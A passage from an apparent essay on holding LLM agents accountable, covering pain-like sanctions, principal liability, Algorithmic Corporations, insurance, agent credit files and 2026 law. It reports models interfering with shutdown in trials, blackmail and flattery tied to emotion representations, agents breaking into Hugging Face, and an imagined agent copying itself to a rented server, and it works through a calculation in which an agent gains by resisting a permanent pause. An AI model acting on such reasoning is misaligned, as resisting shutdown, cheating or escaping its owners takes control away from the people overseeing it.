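3. In people, pain connects a consequence with later conduct. Hu and Rong define pain by this function, as the mechanism by which a continuing system encodes a consequence so that it acts differently later. The definition leaves open whether the system feels anything.
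4. To receive such a signal, a system needs a "body", which can be software but must meet four conditions.

For the third step, Hu and Rong cite a gambling experiment in which patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could explain the rules and predict the results of risky choices, yet kept making harmful ones. An LLM agent might likewise describe a penalty correctly and ignore it, although brain injuries are only indirect evidence about language models.

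| Condition | What it requires | Why Hu and Rong think LLM agents fail |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A definite entity that the signal protects | Simple attacks can get past a model's safety training and change how it behaves |
| Accumulation | A lasting place where signals build up | Anyone running the agent can clear its context, detach its memory or copy it |
| Consolidation | Conversion of the signals into a durable change | The weights stay fixed during use, and later training can erase earlier lessons |
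| Response | Later actions that depend on this change | A message about a punishment has no effect once someone removes it |

### Memory, retraining and the single continuing entity

A note in data agent A's memory, such as a reminder to include returned goods, seems to meet some of these conditions. Notes accumulate, and they can change what the agent reports. Hu and Rong reply that a note doesn't change the weights, which produce the agent's actions. But they also describe an agent as a combination of weights, prompts, tools, memory and credentials, and by that description a new note does change the agent. The stronger objection is that the note is easy to delete.

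Hu and Rong accept that retraining can meet the fourth condition, but they doubt the change will last. The supplier could also keep running an old copy. Hu and Rong's claim that current agents meet none of the conditions therefore seems too strong for agents with persistent memory or regular retraining. The claim that no current system guarantees all four at once is easier to defend.

Hu and Rong also require that the same entity that acted change its future behaviour, but repeat errors can be prevented without this. If A's supplier replaces the model in all forty copies with a better one, customers get better figures even though the old model has learned nothing.

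A penalty deters an agent less if the agent may no longer exist when the penalty arrives. Suppose an agent could gain 150 dollars by cheating, and the penalty is 400 dollars but arrives ten days later. If there is only a 30% chance that the same agent will still exist then, the expected penalty is 120 dollars, which leaves an expected gain of 30 dollars from cheating.

Even so, deterrence may not need all four conditions, though Hu and Rong claim it does. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, some LLM agents cooperated before any penalty was imposed, although their weights did not change during the game. Anticipating a penalty within one task can apparently be enough to deter an agent.

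### Whether a system that registers sanctions might suffer

Researchers have found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. These representations affect its behaviour, including how often it resorts to blackmail or flatters users. Hu and Rong suggest that, as one route to agents that meet the conditions, a developer could try to connect these representations to an external sanction and to a learning method that makes the effect last. Each of these parts is still an open research problem.

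Such a system might suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide moratorium on research that could create artificial suffering, and Hu and Rong acknowledge that a distress signal designed for others to control is the kind of thing that worries him. They give three replies:

- Their conditions describe a mechanism and take no position on whether it involves experience.
- Deploying agents that cannot receive consequences does not avoid suffering, because people then bear the consequences.
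- They do not argue for building such agents. They argue that high-stakes deployment requires them, and that not deploying agents is the alternative.

The second reply is stronger when someone could go to prison for an agent's actions than when the consequence is money. If an insurer pays the 900 dollars and the supplier retrains data agent A by ordinary means, nobody needs to suffer much. For now, Hu and Rong would keep people responsible, under stricter conditions than most current proposals set.

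### Where else the consequence could fall

Several arrangements place the consequence on someone or something other than the model that chose the action:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can change the agent | If no owner can be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability of the principal | The person or company behind the agent | The principal, if it controls the model, instructions or permissions | The victim usually bears the loss |
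| Algorithmic Corporation | The corporation, and in some cases its owner | The AI systems that manage it, or whoever trains them | The corporation's own assets can still pay, but an unregistered agent is outside the scheme |
| Deposit | Whoever supplied the deposit | The agent's supplier, which has a reason to protect the deposit | The deposit still pays, up to its size |
| Insurance | The insurer, which may then recover the money | The agent's supplier, perhaps as a condition of cover | An existing policy may pay, but the insurer cannot recover the money |
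| Credit file | Nobody automatically | Whoever runs the agent, or the agent itself | Others can still refuse to deal with the agent |

### Principals and moral crumple zones

Making the principal liable gives the victim someone to sue, but the person who takes the blame may have had little control over the agent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

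Hu and Rong use the example of an Uber test car that, while driving itself, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Uber had disabled the emergency braking during tests to prevent erratic driving.

Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal liability. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so the case is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. She may have been at fault and also taken blame for Uber's decisions.

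The stock manager in the purchase case could end up in a similar position. Suppose the manager has to approve 300 orders a day, with ten seconds for each. Nobody can recount the shelves in that time, so blaming the manager for the loss would mostly protect whoever designed the process.

Hu and Rong would therefore allow high-stakes agents only if a human principal:

- can intervene in the agent's decisions as fast as the agent makes them
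- is liable in proportion to this actual control
- has the power to restrict or stop the agent, which nobody can take away.

The first condition would exclude many existing agents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that detailed human supervision is often impossible because agents do so much so quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At that length, its roughly 17,600 recorded actions came every 12 seconds on average.

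A company can also control an agent before using it, by choosing the model, limiting its permissions and testing it. Liability gives the company a reason to do these things well even if nobody can review each action. It seems fairer to hold the company liable for these choices than to blame an employee who had ten seconds to approve an order.

### The Algorithmic Corporation

To show why the principal's liability is not enough, Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. Holding Wal-Mart liable can make sense if it could have screened or supervised the employee better. But the employee knows the plan and can prevent the crime by not committing it, so the law also needs a way to deter the employee.

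Their proposed legal entity, the Algorithmic Corporation or "A-corp", would work like this:

1. Identifiable people own the corporation, and changes of ownership take effect only once they are on a public record.
2. The owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can grant limited permissions to other AI systems.
3. The corporation can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Any action that carries its certificate counts as its own, so it cannot blame a sub-agent for exceeding its authority.
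4. If the corporation causes harm, it pays damages from its own assets.

Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to protect these assets because they need money and computing power to pursue their goals. Badly run corporations would go out of business.

Owners would normally risk only what they had invested. If the checker belonged to an A-corp with 500 dollars and owed its full Shapley share of 600, the A-corp would be 100 dollars short. Its owner might have to pay the remaining 100 if the owner could reasonably have prevented the loss. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to set up A-corps voluntarily, and suggest that governments could require them for access to markets or computing power.

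Hu and Rong raise three objections. A fine takes money from the corporation but does not change the model that made the decision. Bankruptcy removes bad corporations, but the AI systems inside them do not learn from it. And a system may prioritize completing its task over preserving the corporation. As evidence for the last objection, they cite more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The most resistant model did so up to 97% of the time, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

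The first two objections do not rule out deterrence, because an AI manager that expects a fine could avoid it without any change to its weights. The third is more serious, but the trials tested shutdown rather than managing money. A better test would let AI managers profit by breaking a rule and vary the size of the fine.

A reputation could give an agent something to lose even if it has no legal entity. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), the law professor Wulf Kaal argues that an agent may accept a temporary pause to keep its record, but an indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it.

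An agent that values future earnings can have reason to accept a temporary pause but resist a permanent one. Suppose it expects its record to bring in 100 dollars, a temporary pause would cost it 20 dollars, and resisting either kind of pause carries a 60% chance of losing everything. Accepting the temporary pause costs 20 dollars and resisting costs an expected 60, so the agent should accept. If the pause is permanent, accepting costs all 100 dollars and resisting still costs an expected 60, so the agent does better by resisting. It is uncertain whether current LLM agents value future earnings at all.

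In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose giving AI systems legal personhood in any form, arguing that it would be unjustified and disastrous. They recommend that AI systems be registered, stay under the control of natural persons, and make decisions that people can read.

### Deposits and insurance

A deposit is the simplest way to make sure some money is available. If data agent A's supplier has left 400 dollars with a marketplace, the business can collect A's 150-dollar share even if the supplier has disappeared. A supplier that wants its deposit back also has a reason to correct A's figures.

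Insurance can cover losses larger than any deposit. A policy brief from the European think tank interface recommends insurance that pays victims promptly and then recovers the money from the responsible parties, as some systems do for automated vehicles. The business would not have to wait while the suppliers argued about who caused the loss.

Premiums can also encourage improvements. With the error rates used earlier (10% for each data agent and 5% for the checker, all independent), at least one figure is wrong on 19% of orders, so the average loss is

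0.19 × 0.05 × $900 = $8.55 per order

An insurer would charge at least this much. If a better checker missed half as many errors, the average loss would fall to about $4.28, and an insurer that followed the record could lower the premium.

Agents that share a model are harder to insure, because one fault can produce many claims at once. Some insurers have avoided the risk altogether, including W. R. Berkley, which introduced an "absolute" exclusion for AI in several kinds of business liability policy. Companies with similar agents could instead cover one another through a mutual pool, as shipowners do. This would give them a reason to check each other's safety practices, but a pool whose members all used the same model could run out of money after a single fault.

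### Agents with no owner

Lopez (2026) points out in a Fortune opinion piece, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, that California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face attack because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, then imagines an agent called Lucy that has moved its money to a wallet only it controls and copied itself to a rented server, and whose origin nobody can determine.

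Lopez says that no such agent has been documented, but that current technology would allow one. Identity systems may help when an agent's owner is hard to find. On 10 November 2026, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service as a project to help people verify who is behind an agent, but it would not help with an agent that has nobody behind it.

Lopez proposes a credit system for AI agents. A credit file could belong to the agent itself, so it would not depend on finding an owner. Before renting a server to the agent Lucy, a company could check whether Lucy had paid earlier bills and whether anyone had linked it to a break-in. A refusal would matter to Lucy because it needs computing power to keep running.

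The threat of a bad credit file is weak if even one company rents servers without checking files, or if Lucy can make a copy with a new name and an empty file. Companies could ask agents with empty files for a deposit, which would also provide some money for victims, something a credit file alone can't do.

### Agents that give and demand explanations

Cranefield and Oren start from what an agent itself would need to take part in accountability, by explaining its conduct and asking other agents to explain theirs. Questions and a judgement follow the explanation, as in Bovens's definition.

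In the purchase case, the business's accounting agent might ask the checker why it passed the figures. The checker could answer that both data agents had reported plausible numbers. The accounting agent might then ask data agent A why its figure left out returned goods, and A could show that the inventory database had no entry for returns.

The judgement need not be a punishment. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies:

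- redress, such as cancelling the order if there is still time
- a sanction on the responsible party
- compensation for the 900 dollars
- a guarantee against repetition, such as adding returns to the database.

Only the sanction depends on the agent registering a penalty. A new rule or a corrected database can improve the next order even if the supplier has since replaced every agent. The approach is therefore useful for current LLM agents, which may not meet Hu and Rong's conditions.

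An LLM agent can give a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with its decision, so the business needs to check the explanation against the log. Being held to account can also make people overly cautious. Cranefield and Oren think rational agents should avoid such overcaution unless their designers build in human biases. But caution can be rational too, as when a checker refuses confusing orders to protect its record.

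Someone also needs the power to enforce the result. The business can withdraw the checker's access if it refuses to answer, or claim compensation from its supplier. An agent like Lucy could ignore the questions, unless the companies it depends on made answering a condition of service.

### The law in late 2026

Under current US and EU law, an AI agent cannot owe damages, so claims are made against people and companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot described a bereavement fare policy that did not exist. Hu and Rong accept that the ruling settled who had to pay, but point out that the airline could not control the model's answers in real time.

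The EU has no separate liability law for AI. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

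The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for an injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive doesn't cover a business's purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help to recover the 900 dollars.

In the United States, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main rules. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. The bill has not become law, and it would not apply to ordinary errors such as a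 wrong stock figure.

*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) discusses a draft law that would give shopping agents and similar assistants a legal duty to act in the consumer's interests. Under this law, Amazon's assistant, for example, could not favour Amazon at the user's expense.

In a test of existing law, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

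Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the penalties would total only $400,000, although it might count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect future agents more directly than a fine, because OpenAI controls both the models and the tests.

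Contracts may matter more than any of these measures for a loss like the one in the purchase case. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the supplier of data agent A had built it on that provider's model, the supplier might have to pay the business 150 dollars and be unable to recover the money from the provider, even if only the provider could retrain the model.
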